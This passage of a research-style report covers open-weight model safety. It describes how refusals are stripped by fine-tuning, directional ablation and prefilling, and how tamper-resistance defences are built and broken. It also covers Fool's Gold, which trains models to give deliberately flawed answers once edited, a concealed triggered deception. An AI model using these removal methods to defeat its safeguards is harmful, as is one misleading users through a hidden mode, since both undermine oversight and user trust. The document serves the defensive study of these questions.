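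### OpenAI's worst-case test

Wallace and colleagues simulated an attacker with strong technical skills, the ability to collect specialised data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. OpenAI was fairly explicit about these assumptions. Zhang (2026) argues in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* that developers often leave such assumptions vague, which makes their results hard to interpret.

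The researchers started from a nearly finished version of gpt-oss-120b and trained it further by reinforcement learning, using the same system that OpenAI uses for its own reasoning models. They trained one version only to stop refusing. They also trained a second version to answer biology questions and find mistakes in laboratory procedures, with access to a web browser. They trained a third on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, security puzzles where the solver breaks into a practice system to retrieve a hidden piece of text.

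They compared these versions with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with OpenAI's closed model o3. OpenAI had rated o3 below its "High" capability level. In biology, a model reaches that level if it can give novices meaningful help to create known biological threats.

Training made a large difference in biology. On long questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the biology version scored above the researchers' estimate for human experts. The biology version scored one point higher than o3 on a test of practical laboratory knowledge but lower than o3 on OpenAI's other biology tests. It remained below expert level at debugging laboratory procedures. On four tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better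 than DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser.

Training raised scores on professional-level cybersecurity challenges only slightly, within the margin of error. No model completed any of the five simulated network attacks without hints. The released model had never refused the cybersecurity tasks, so there were no refusals to remove, and most of its failures came from general weaknesses such as managing time badly and giving up too soon. An attacker could do better by making repeated attempts, but the researchers estimated that solving 75% of the professional challenges would take 367 attempts at each. That would be feasible for someone searching public code for flaws, but probably not for someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

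Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add to the biological capabilities of open models, but only slightly. Their comparison was cautious in one respect, because they gave the rival open models neither the extra training nor the same tools, and so understated what an attacker could do with those models. The conclusion also depended on timing, since gpt-oss looked like a small addition partly because of the strength of Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, which came out while OpenAI was still testing. The researchers warned that a series of releases could reach a dangerous level even if each was only a little more capable than the last.

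The numbers are also specific to August 2025. By the following summer, Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored close to leading closed models on popular benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026). OpenAI's result can't be applied to a model that strong.

The simulated attacker didn't have the base model, so the test doesn't measure what publishing it would have added. But Wallace and colleagues attributed most of the improvement in biology to removing refusals and adding the browser, and an outsider can do both with the tuned weights. The base model would also have had the same knowledge gaps as the tuned one, since OpenAI filtered the text before pretraining. Those gaps may be small, because OpenAI's o4-mini, which had about twice as much biology-related text in pretraining as gpt-oss, performed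 about the same on biology tests once the researchers had removed its refusals as well.

### Turning gpt-oss back into something like a base model

Within two weeks of the release, Jack Morris, a doctoral student at Cornell Tech and researcher at Meta, published a version of gpt-oss-20b that behaves much like a base model. According to VentureBeat (2025), Morris first tried to prompt the model into producing ordinary text continuations, which didn't work. After a conversation with OpenAI co-founder John Schulman, Morris reasoned that most of what the model learned in pretraining must still be in its weights, so a small change might be enough to restore the old behaviour.

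Morris trained an adapter with about 60 million weights, or 0.3% of the model's total, on about 20,000 ordinary web documents. Morris wanted the model to continue text freely again without learning anything new. Training the adapter took four days on eight processors, or about 770 processor-hours, compared with the more than 200,000 OpenAI needed to train the original model.

The altered model continues text without reasoning step by step, and it produces material that the original would refuse to write. It also reproduced passages word for word from three of the six books that Morris tried. But it sometimes still behaves like a polite chatbot when the input looks like a conversation between a human and an assistant, and it can still work through reasoning problems in OpenAI's chat format, though less well than before.

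These observations come from short, informal tests. The altered model is also a poor choice for misuse. Training the tuned model to comply, as Wallace and colleagues did, removes refusals while preserving its ability to reason and follow instructions. Morris's version is more useful for studying what a model memorised.

### Recovered or imitated

Morris told critics that the project had "recovered the base model's *distribution* with some error", not the original weights. The distribution is the set of probabilities the base model gives to possible continuations of a text. Even this weaker claim is hard to check, because only OpenAI has the original base model.

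The four-weight model from earlier shows how an imitation can match the original in one situation and differ in another. The base model was $B$ and the tuned model $T$, which ended letters with a greeting. Suppose an outsider who has only $T$ trains it on ordinary letters until the greeting disappears, and gets the imitation $I$:

$$B=\begin{pmatrix}4&1\\2&3\end{pmatrix}\qquad T=\begin{pmatrix}5&2\\5&4\end{pmatrix}\qquad I=\begin{pmatrix}5&1\\5&3\end{pmatrix}$$

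At the end of a letter, where the input is $(0,1)$, the imitation gives $(1,3)$, like the base model. For the input $(1,0)$, the imitation gives $(5,5)$, like the tuned model, while the base model gives $(4,2)$. If that second input stands for a conversation in chat format, the outsider's model writes letters like the base model and still chats like an assistant, which is roughly what Morris found.

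The imitation is also no use for finding out what the developer's tuning changed. Subtracting $I$ from $T$ gives only the outsider's own change in reverse:

$$T-I=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\0&1\end{pmatrix}\qquad\text{whereas}\qquad T-B=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\3&1\end{pmatrix}$$

Similarly, subtracting Morris's weights from OpenAI's would give Morris's adapter with the signs flipped. An auditor could not use it to find anything that OpenAI's post-training had put into the model.

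The book passages are the best evidence that the adapter recovered something from the base model. A small adapter trained on 20,000 web pages is very unlikely to have memorized three books, so the text was almost certainly in the tuned weights already. This shows that the memorized text survived post-training, but not that the altered model's probabilities match the base model's in general. The score of three out of six also depends on the choice of books, since *Memorization* (2025) reports that models reproduce popular books more readily, probably because copies of them appear more often in the training text.

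Other work has recovered memorised books without trying to rebuild a base model. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* describes an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned DeepSeek-V3.1, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro to write out a whole passage when given a summary of its plot. The models then reproduced up to 85–90% of the text of copyrighted books outside the fine-tuning data. Fine-tuning on Haruki Murakami's novels alone led them to reproduce text by more than 30 unrelated authors. Fine-tuning on synthetic text had almost no such effect, which suggests that the real prose restored access to text the models had already memorised rather than teaching them a new skill. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro are closed models with no public base version, so withholding a base model evidently doesn't prevent the extraction of text it memorised.

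A small adapter also seems a plausible way to do this. *Memorization* traced the return of suppressed book text in the tuned version of Llama 3.1 to changes in a tiny fraction of the weights.

The obvious check is to repeat Morris's procedure on a tuned model whose base model is public, then compare the altered model's probabilities with the base model's on text that the adapter's designer had neither seen nor used in training. Morris told VentureBeat that the next step would be a comparison using tuned models such as Qwen's, some of which have public base versions. Until someone reports such a comparison, "base-like" is a safer description of the altered gpt-oss than "base".

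### What several tuned versions reveal together

Outsiders can recover the exact weights of a hidden model when several versions of it have been published, each tuned with a different adapter. *Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models* (Horwitz, Kahana and Hoshen, 2024) shows how to do this, even when the publisher has merged the adapters into the weights so that every version looks like an ordinary complete model.

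A list of three weights shows why this can work. Suppose the hidden model's weights are 6, 2 and 9, and each tuned version changes just one of them:

| | First weight | Second weight | Third weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | 8 | 2 | 9 |
| Version 2 | 6 | 5 | 9 |
| Version 3 | 6 | 2 | 4 |

In each column, two of the three versions have the same number, and that number is the original. Version 1 alone would not show that the 8 is the changed weight. If all three weights had been changed in every version, no column would have matching numbers.

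A real adapter changes nearly every number in a matrix, so a simple vote wouldn't work. But it can change them only in a few patterns, because its whole effect is the sum of a small number of the simple pieces that singular value decomposition finds. If $W$ is the hidden matrix and $M_i$ is the change made by the $i$-th adapter, each published matrix is

$$W_i=W+M_i$$

Horwitz and colleagues looked for one shared $W$ that leaves only a small adapter-like change to explain in every version. In mathematical terms, they minimised

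$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lVert W_i-W-M_i\rVert^2$$

while allowing each $M_i$ at most $r$ simple pieces. Their method takes the average of the versions as a first guess at $W$, works out the best adapter-like change for each version, removes those changes and averages again. The guess improves with each round, and the method needs neither training data nor any text run through the models.

The formula also shows where the method fails. With a single version, setting $W=W_1$ and $M_1=0$ makes the sum exactly zero, but so does any other $W$ that differs from $W_1$ by a small adapter, so an outsider can't tell which $W$ is correct. If the developer retrained all the weights, $M_i$ could be any matrix, and every $W$ would fit perfectly however many versions there were. Recovering $W$ would then require some other information about the changes, for example that they are small. Horwitz and colleagues called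 full retraining "probably the hardest case" and left it for future work.

The method was very accurate when its conditions held. A model recovered from five tuned versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion, all from a public adapter-sharing site, produced nearly the same pictures as the original. On a scale where 0 means no visible difference, the gap was 0.009, compared with 0.514 for a typical tuned version. For Mistral 7B, a language model that the researchers tuned themselves, good recovery required 12 versions trained on example responses or 8 trained on preferences. With preference training, the typical squared error in the recovered weights was more than a trillion times smaller than the tuned models' distance from the original. The computation took under five minutes on a cluster of desktop machines.

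All three source models in the study were already public, so the researchers could check the recovered weights against the originals. When they wrote the paper, they knew of no developer that had kept a language model private while publishing several versions of it aligned with adapters. The result is therefore a warning to developers who might do so, and no existing release is known to have exposed its base model this way.

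This method of recovering hidden weights doesn't threaten gpt-oss. OpenAI published one tuned model of each size, and the two sizes have different numbers of layers, so they can't be two versions of one set of weights. Outsiders have since tuned gpt-oss in many ways, and OpenAI built a pair of safety classifiers, gpt-oss-safeguard, from it. But all of these models start from the tuned gpt-oss, so combining them would at best recover weights that anyone can already download. OpenAI also stored over 90% of the weights at only 4.25 bits each. Such coarse rounding would probably blur the tiny differences that made recovery so precise for Mistral.

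### Which releases include a base model

Some developers still publish base models and intermediate checkpoints. Laubrock used public base versions of Qwen3, OLMo 3 and Apertus 1.5, as well as checkpoints from the separate stages of post-training for OLMo 3 and Apertus 1.5. OLMo 3 has three lines of tuned models that start from the same base model: one for reasoning, one for conversation and one that went straight to reinforcement learning. These would make a good test of whether a base model can ever be recovered from several extensively tuned versions, because the result could be checked against the public base model.

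It is less clear whether the largest models of 2026 have public base versions. Their developers present them mainly as finished assistants or agents. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* describes a model with 2.8 trillion weights for long coding and research tasks. Mistral promotes Large 4, which has a trillion weights, for coding and cyber defence, and offers it with three reasoning modes. Amazon (2026) introduced Ergo as "an agentic reasoning model built for real-world work". TrustList's directory entry, *Ergo*, lists the model's weights at three levels of numerical precision but lists no separate base version.

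| Release | Year | Public base model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 2025 | Yes |
| Kimi K2 | 2025 | Yes |
| gpt-oss | 2025 | No |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2025 | Yes |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 2026 | Yes |
| Kimi K3 | 2026 | Not confirmed |
| Mistral Large 4 | 2026 | Not confirmed |
| Amazon Ergo | 2026 | None listed |
| Latest Qwen, DeepSeek and GLM models | 2026 | Not confirmed |

A base model from an earlier generation cannot replace a missing one. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K2* (2025) collection includes a base model with a trillion weights, but Kimi K3 is nearly three times as large and has a different internal design, so the two models' weights cannot be matched up and subtracted.

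Few people download base models, even when they are available. In November 2025, the Kimi K2 collection listed about 4,700 downloads for the base model and 96,300 for the first tuned version. Auditors are among those who want base models, because Zhong and Raghunathan's method for finding hidden behaviour worked much less reliably without one. Withholding the base model therefore makes auditing harder but does little to hinder an attacker who wants to remove refusals from the tuned model.

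## Safeguards trained to survive editing

Withholding the base model doesn't protect a tuned model's refusals, so some researchers have tried to train safeguards that survive changes to the weights, a property known as tamper resistance. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) write in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that enough further training can undo any safeguard, so a developer can only hope to make removal laborious enough to deter attackers.

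### Training against a simulated attacker

Ordinary safety training teaches a model to refuse as it stands. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, tried to make a safeguard hold even after an attacker has trained the model further. Their method, TAR, starts with a model that already has a safeguard. The training program copies the model, trains the copy as an attacker would and measures how much of the safeguard is left. It then adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would do less damage, and repeats the cycle many times with different attacks. If $\theta$ stands for the weights and $A(\theta)$ for the weights after a simulated attack, the program tries to minimise

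$$\lambda\,L_{\text{safeguard}}\big(A(\theta)\big)+L_{\text{ordinary}}(\theta)$$

The first term grows when the attack weakens the safeguard, and the second grows when the model gets worse at ordinary tasks. The number $\lambda$ sets the balance between them.

In the main experiment, Tamirisa and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B to lose its knowledge of hazardous biology, applied TAR and then attacked the result in 26 ways. After the attacks, the model averaged 35.2% on a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology. The original model scored 70.5%, and guessing gives 25%. A model protected by RMU, the unlearning method behind Zephyr-RMU, returned to 64.9%. But TAR also cut accuracy on unrelated subjects from 67.3% to 54.7%.

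TAR was much less effective at preserving refusals. After further training, attacks succeeded on 63.9% of harmful requests, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary tuned model. Before any attack, the protected model scored 6.3 out of 10 for conversation, down from 8.1.

Later methods build on the same idea. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) introduces one, PATCHER, which trains the model against stronger simulated attacks. PATCHER continued to outperform other defences as the attacker trained for longer, though the same researchers designed both the defence and the attacks.

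### Spreading refusal out

Directional ablation works well because one direction carries so much of a model's refusal, so another approach is to spread refusal out. *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks* (2025) did this by training models to refuse at greater length. Ablation lowered the refusal rates of ordinary models by 70 to 80 percentage points, but models trained this way still refused more than 90% of the time. The training lowered their scores on a test of general knowledge by about 1%. Ablation damaged their other abilities more than it did those of ordinary models, and none stayed fully coherent, which suggests that refusal had become more entangled with those abilities.

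These results are for the standard form of ablation, and an attacker may try others. *Fool's Gold* (Russinovich, 2026), a Microsoft paper, describes two related defences. The first, DeepRefusal, removes refusal directions during training, so the model has to rebuild its refusals without them. The second plants a decoy signal for attackers to find and remove instead of the real refusal direction. When attackers searched again with the decoy in mind, they succeeded 65% of the time.

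Hiding the refusal direction has had mixed results too. Truong (2026), in *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases*, disguised the activations that trigger refusal and corrected the later layers to match. After ablation, the defended Llama 3 8B scored only 2.16 points higher on refusal than the undefended version. Gemma 2 9B gained 14.70 points, but it lost more of its usefulness, and harmful outputs were about as common as without the defence.

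### Attacks that need no training

TAR's designers tested it against attackers who train the model further. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, asked whether an attacker needs to train the model at all. A model that has lost its refusals in the ordinary way keeps its knowledge from pretraining, so removing or bypassing the refusals may be enough.

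SEAM is a defence meant to make harmful training backfire. It arranges the weights so that any training step that makes the model better at harmful answers makes it worse at everything else. Kuo and colleagues tested SEAM and TAR against directional ablation and against prefilling, which means writing the first few words of a compliant answer and letting the model continue. Neither attack involves training. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that Llama 3.1 8B answered before and after ablation, on three standard sets of requests.

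| Defence | BeaverTails | AdvBench | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 13 → 85 | 5 → 97 | 7 → 97 |
| SEAM | 2 → 73 | 0 → 96 | 1 → 93 |
| TAR | 5 → 26 | 4 → 62 | 29 → 33 |

Prefilling alone had little effect on these models, though it worked better on some smaller ones. *Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLM Defenses Without Fine-tuning*, the version of the work presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, summarizes the results as a rise in the share of requests answered from under 10% to between 16% and 97%. The starting figure of under 10% is not quite accurate, since the TAR model answered 29% of the HarmBench requests before any attack.

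SEAM's protection against ablation was clearly weak. TAR held up better, but how much better is unclear. Elsewhere in the paper, what should be the same attack succeeded against TAR 68% of the time on AdvBench and 77% on HarmBench. The TAR model also scored 47.4% on a test of general knowledge, compared with 68.0% for the original model, so some of its resistance may have come from being a worse model.

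The figures also depend on a generous definition of success. Kuo and colleagues tried up to 96 variants of ablation and counted a request as answered if any of them worked. With a single variant chosen in advance, the success rate against SEAM was 58% on BeaverTails and 84% on AdvBench, but only 8% on HarmBench. Ten variants chosen in advance recovered about 85% of the full effect on average. Counting success by any variant is a fair way to test a defence, because someone with the weights can keep trying with little effort.

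Kuo and colleagues then added simulated ablation to the training, much as TAR simulates further training. On Llama 3.1 8B, this cut ablation's success rate from 99% to 65% but left that of further training at about 77%. Combining it with TAR brought the rates to 67% for ablation and 43% for further training. Each defence mainly helped against the attack its designers had simulated. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, also from ICML 2026, similarly argues that resistance to harmful training is only part of tamper resistance, because people who run a model themselves can manipulate its prompts or activations with far fewer resources.

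### Testing claims of durability

The original tests made these defences look stronger than they were, even against further training. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) re-tested TAR and a similar defence, RepNoise. They began by repeating the designers' own attacks with the training data in a different random order. They ran three of the attacks on TAR five times each, and the most successful run of each attack raised the model's score on hazardous biology above 60%, close to its score before the defence was applied. The published results fell within the range of the repeated runs, so the designers had reported them accurately but had not run the attacks often enough to see the worst case.

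Small changes made the attacks more reliable. TAR had worked partly by making the first steps of an attacker's training unstable, which damaged the model, and a slightly different training schedule avoided this. Asking the same hazardous biology questions in chat format instead of the standard format also raised an early TAR model's score from about 25%, the level expected from guessing, to over 45%.

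Qi and colleagues also found side effects that the original tests had missed. The later TAR model often answered harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?" with nonsense, and its score on school mathematics problems fell from 74.4% to 4.8%. It also complied with 32.2% of one set of harmful requests unrelated to weapons, up from 22.2% before the defence.

An attacker can also train for longer. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) points out that the developer must settle on a defence before release, while the attacker decides afterwards how much training to do. In the harmless greeting example, suppose the model greets the user as long as some internal score is above zero. The score starts at 10 and each step of an attacker's training lowers it by 1, so the greeting is gone after 10 steps. The developer rehearses against attacks of 64 steps and finds weights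 from which each step lowers the score by only 0.1, so the score is still 3.6 after 64 steps. But the rehearsals didn't cover any later steps, and if the score then falls by 1 per step again, the greeting disappears at step 68.

Zloczower and colleagues applied six defences to four models and attacked each combination at three training speeds, making 72 runs. In every run, the model was more harmful at the end than at release. This result counts even small increases, but the average increase was large, at 0.372 on a scale from 0 to 1. On Llama 3.1 8B at the highest speed, the defended models ended within 0.013 of the undefended one. However, one defence kept harmfulness low throughout on Zephyr 7B, and in several runs the model became harmful only by losing general ability, which is a partial success for the defender.

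In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ran a broader comparison of nine attacks on 21 models, including five defended versions of Llama 3 8B. They searched for the most effective form of each attack and counted it only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on a knowledge test. For every model, at least one attack raised harmfulness above 0.74 on the same kind of scale. Llama 3 and Qwen3 gave opposite results on whether base or tuned models resisted better. Hossain and colleagues also cite Casper and colleagues' finding that designers often report resistance to thousands of training steps or more, but the best defences have lasted only several hundred in tests by other people.

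Little had changed by late 2026. In October, *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) still described existing defences as having limited robustness to adaptive attacks, and also raised doubts about filtering the pretraining data. In November, Tse and colleagues wrote that current safeguards typically fail against at least one of the things a downstream user can do, which also include merging, compressing and copying models.

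Qi and colleagues accept that such defences may still make attacks harder, or stop a well-meaning user from breaking the safeguards by accident. But they recommend that designers state exactly which attacks a defence can withstand, as the makers of safes do. A safe with a TL-15 rating, for example, can resist an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes.

### Training the edited model to be wrong

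Fool's Gold, which Microsoft's Mark Russinovich published in August 2026, assumes that attackers will remove a model's refusals and tries to make the answers they get unreliable. Computer security has long used this kind of deception, such as fake files that waste an intruder's time. Russinovich had also helped create the Harry Potter model that gave invented facts about the books. Unlike that model, a Fool's Gold model is supposed to behave normally until someone removes its refusals.

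The training has three aims, which Russinovich combines in a weighted sum. Leaving out the weights, it is

$$L_{\text{decoy}}\big(A(\theta)\big)+L_{\text{refuse}}(\theta)+L_{\text{ordinary}}(\theta)$$

Here $A(\theta)$ is the model after simulated ablation. The first term trains this edited model to give false answers to hazardous requests. The other two train the unedited model to keep refusing those requests and to keep answering harmless ones as before. Each false answer has the length, tone and confidence of a real one, with one critical detail changed. In a second stage, the edited model writes many answers of its own, an AI judge sorts them, and preference training favours the flawed ones. Both stages were necessary. When Russinovich skipped the first on Qwen3-14B, only 4.7% of the edited model's answers had a fatal flaw.

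The model doesn't have to detect that someone has edited it. In the earlier picture with two activations, a letter had 8 units along the greeting's arrow and 1 unit at right angles to it, and a command had 2 units and −1. Suppose training adds a marker word that the model prints whenever this score is above zero:

$$3\times(\text{units at right angles})-(\text{units along the arrow})$$

The letter scores $3-8=-5$ and the command scores $-3-2=-5$, so the marker never appears. Ablation sets the units along the arrow to zero, which changes the letter's score to 3 and the command's to −3. The edited model therefore prints the marker on letters and still treats commands normally. Real models may do this in a more complicated way, but this example shows how removing one signal can cause a behaviour that the signal was suppressing.

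Russinovich ran a similar experiment with a harmless marker on Qwen3-14B. Some copies learned the marker with simulated ablation and others without it, but their training was otherwise the same. On new prompts, the chance that a copy trained with the simulation would start its reply with the marker rose from 0.55% before real ablation to 99.98% afterwards. For the other copies, it fell from 78.31% to 0.14%. This is good evidence that the simulation ties the behaviour to the edit, but it doesn't show that false answers will follow the edit as closely as a fixed word does.

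### Eight models and a test of repeated sampling

The main experiment tested eight models from five families on hazardous questions about chemistry and biology. Russinovich worked out a new ablation attack for each defended model and checked that it had removed the refusals before assessing the answers' quality. An AI judge then checked each answer for a fatal flaw, meaning an error that would make the procedure fail without a layperson knowing why. The table gives the percentage of answers with such a flaw after ablation.

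| Model | Without the defence | With the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 14 | 20 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 13 | 51 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 7 | 65 |
| Qwen3-14B | 19 | 90 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 45 | 73 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 2 | 86 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 6 | 62 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 10 | 51 |

Seven models passed the study's 40% threshold, with rates from 51% to 90%, but Qwen3.5-9B failed. The defence looks more effective on gpt-oss-20b than it was, because nearly half of that model's answers were wrong without it.

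The judge's errors inflate the estimated benefit. In a blinded check, an expert on chemical and biological hazards confirmed 86% of the fatal flaws the judge had identified, but also found flaws in about 40% of the answers it had passed. Many of these flawed answers came from undefended models. Correcting for this cuts the estimated gains roughly in half, though they remain positive for every audited model that had passed the threshold.

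An attacker who asks the same question many times may find the right answer even if most of the answers are wrong. Suppose an edited model gives the correct boiling point of water in 10 of 64 answers. If the other 54 are spread over dozens of different temperatures, the correct answer is still the most common. But if most of them are 90°C, an attacker who picks the most common answer will be wrong. This is why Russinovich trained the models to repeat the same false detail.

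It worked much better on some models than on others. Taking the most common value for each critical detail across 64 answers produced a fully usable procedure on 8.3% of the prompts for Qwen3-14B, 25% for Gemma 4 31B and 62.5% for Qwen3.5-27B. The test used only 24 prompts per model, so 8.3% is two prompts. Even so, the result for Qwen3.5-27B is a clear failure, and Russinovich describes it as one. For several other models, the measurement method didn't work well enough to give an answer.

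The defence also does nothing against someone who gets past the refusals with a prompt instead of editing the weights. Given a simple set of such prompts, the defended Qwen3-14B refused less than 2% of the time, and 19% of its answers had fatal flaws, about the same share as without the defence. Russinovich considers this outside the method's scope, since an unedited model that gave false answers would no longer be behaving normally. But prompting is often easier than editing, so in practice Fool's Gold needs a model that is also hard to jailbreak.

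### The clean twin and the base model

The most important condition is that nobody outside the company has a clean twin, a copy of the tuned model from just before the defence was added. Russinovich says that a public clean twin "voids the defense". An attacker could remove the refusals from the twin instead and get its ordinary answers. The defence is therefore meant for the first release of a new model. All eight models in the study were already public without it, so they served only as stand-ins for new models. Releasing defended versions now would not protect them. The same problem affects TAR and any other defence that a developer adds to a model people can already download.

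Russinovich doesn't discuss what happens when the base model is public, so the following is inferred from how the method works. Subtracting the pretraining base model gives the defence mixed with the rest of the developer's post-training, as in the four-weight example. Subtracting the clean twin would isolate the defence, but someone with the twin would already have the model they want.

The base model would still contain knowledge from the same pretraining text, and nobody has trained it to give false answers. A capable group could do its own post-training and get an assistant without the defence, much as the Allen Institute built Tülu 3 on Meta's base model. That assistant would probably be worse than the developer's at long reasoning and complicated tasks, because developers now put a great deal of work into post-training. A public base model would therefore undermine Fool's Gold more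 when the danger comes from facts learned in pretraining than when it comes from skills learned in post-training.

A base model might also help an attacker spot the false details in the edited model's answers. Russinovich's main claims exclude attackers who have another source of correct information, and a base model could be such a source, though not a very reliable one. In one test, an attacker who could check every critical detail of the edited Qwen3-14B's answers, but not supply missing ones, recovered a correct procedure on 41.7% of prompts. A base model would check details much less reliably, and no known study has tested one for this purpose.

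The base model would also make the defence easier to detect. Zhong and Raghunathan found hidden triggers far more reliably with the base model than without it, and Fool's Gold is also a hidden behaviour with a trigger. But detecting the defence might not be enough to remove it. Russinovich looked for a direction that could be ablated to stop the false answers and didn't find one. Tools that read the activations could identify likely false answers, but discarding those left only about one answer in eight.

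Checkpoints from the middle of post-training fall between these cases. The closer a public checkpoint is to the finished assistant, the better it serves as a clean twin. To get the full benefit of the defence, a developer would have to withhold all these checkpoints, and perhaps the base model too, which would be a real loss to auditors and researchers.

Other companies' models can also weaken this defence. When Russinovich trained the edited Qwen3-14B on unchecked hazardous answers from a different family's edited model, the rate of fatal flaws fell from 83% to 30%. Training on deliberately falsified versions of those answers didn't help, so the improvement came from the information in them. But an attacker who has access to a model that gives those answers could use it directly. The defence is therefore worth most when the new model can do something dangerous that no other available model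 can.

### Misleading legitimate users

Some people who run edited models mean no harm. They may have removed refusals because the model declined reasonable requests, or downloaded an edited copy without knowing how it was made. A confident false answer could get somebody hurt, whereas a refusal is only annoying. This risk is a serious objection, and the paper's evidence supports it.

A procedure that fails can still be dangerous. In an audit of 448 outputs, 6.9% of those from defended models contained a change that could make the procedure more hazardous, compared with 1.3% of the naturally flawed answers from undefended models. Russinovich accepts that the study doesn't show how to produce false answers that are reliably safe.

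The false answers also spread beyond chemistry and biology. On other harmful requests that involve a procedure, 41% of the edited Qwen3-14B's answers had fatal flaws, compared with 8% without the defence. This helps the defender when the person asking is an attacker, but people with legitimate reasons to ask may also find an edited model untrustworthy on subjects the developer never had in mind.

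Ordinary users of the unedited model fared much better, though some models became less accurate. Russinovich tested seven models on harmless questions about laboratory protocols. Correct answers fell by about one percentage point on average, but the unedited gpt-oss-20b gave specific wrong values around 5 points more often. After ablation, its correct answers on the same questions fell by 9.8 points. Scores for general knowledge and mathematics hardly changed, so a developer who checked only those would miss the problem.

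Russinovich recommends a notice with the model and some way to trace where copies came from, and has not released any of the defended models. A notice would help people who edit the model themselves. It would do less for people who download an edited copy, because the uploader can leave the notice out. The notice would also alert attackers, but the method doesn't depend on secrecy alone, because an attacker who knows that some answers are false still doesn't know which ones.

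Fool's Gold could also mislead safety testers. Someone who ablated a Fool's Gold model to measure its worst-case risk, much as OpenAI trained away the refusals of gpt-oss, might underestimate what it knew. Other tests would show nothing unusual, because many check whether an answer contains certain kinds of content, but not whether it is correct. On one such test, FORTRESS, the defence didn't change the scores of any of the six models tested. Russinovich also falsified 24 high-scoring answers, and none lost credit.

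The paper acknowledges that the same training could hide malicious behaviour. A company that used it would be asking the public to accept a model with a concealed mode for giving false answers, while auditors are trying to develop tools to find such modes in other developers' models. Privately giving auditors a version of the model without the defence would let them check what the defence had changed, but everyone else would have to trust the auditors.

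## Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the base model

Fool's Gold fails if a version of the model without the safeguard is also public. A developer can avoid this problem by removing text about a dangerous subject from the pretraining data, so that no version of the model learns about that subject.

Suppose a developer deletes every letter that ends with a greeting from the pretraining text. The base model doesn't learn to end letters with a greeting, and neither does the tuned model unless post-training teaches it. An outsider who has both models can compare their outputs, subtract their weights or copy activations between them, but this only shows what post-training changed. If neither model learned the greeting, the outsider has to supply it by training a model on letters with greetings or putting one in the prompt. The strength of the defence depends on how much the outsider has to supply.

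### Filtering out biology

The main test of this idea is *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), a study by the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. The researchers pretrained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of text. The models differed mainly in which documents the researchers had removed to leave out biology that could help someone make a weapon. The researchers used the subjects covered by WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test on topics such as virology, as a fairly harmless stand-in for this knowledge.

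The filter has two stages. The first searches each document for 6,178 specialist terms, which the researchers used a language model to extract from scientific papers on these subjects. Any document that contains at least two of the terms goes to the second stage, a small classifier that estimates whether the document is about an unwanted subject. The word search takes little computation and clears over 91% of documents, so filtering added less than 1% to the computation needed for training. In a test that included ordinary web pages, the word search caught 98% of the relevant documents, but more than half of the documents it flagged were harmless.

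The "strong" filter removed every flagged document without using the classifier. This removed 8.42% of documents from the main part of pretraining and 9.36% from a shorter final phase. The "weak" filter was the same in the main part but used the classifier in the final phase, where it removed only 4.96%.

A model can beat chance on WMDP-Bio without reading the questions. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, and three other language models all answered the same 405 of the 1,273 questions correctly when shown only the options. O'Brien and colleagues removed those 405 questions. They also ran a version of the test that never shows the options together and instead measures the probability the model assigns to each answer. Guessing scores 25% on both versions. The table gives the results in per cent.

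| Model | Hazardous biology, options shown | Hazardous biology, options not shown | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0 | 36.3 | 56.1 |
| Strong filter | 35.4 | 24.4 | 55.5 |
| Weak filter | 34.0 | 26.8 | 57.9 |

General ability hardly changed. On the version of the test without answer options, the filtered models did about as well as guessing. On the version with options, they kept at least half of the unfiltered model's lead over guessing, perhaps because they could still rule out unlikely answers. But even the unfiltered model had little dangerous knowledge. By comparison, Llama 3.1 8B, a tuned model of similar size, scored 64.6% on the version with options.

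### Ten thousand steps of further training

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material by training them on 305 million tokens of papers about the unwanted subjects, for up to 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted this throughout, while earlier defences had typically failed within several hundred steps. Training on unrelated encyclopaedia text didn't raise the filtered models' scores, but it quickly undid a circuit breaker the researchers had added to the unfiltered model.

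The researchers acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not many in absolute terms. The attack took about 17 hours on two processors, and anyone who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands more. They expect good training data to be harder to get than computing power. The WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to create, and truly dangerous material would presumably be harder to assemble. But nobody has measured how much of that material an attacker would need.

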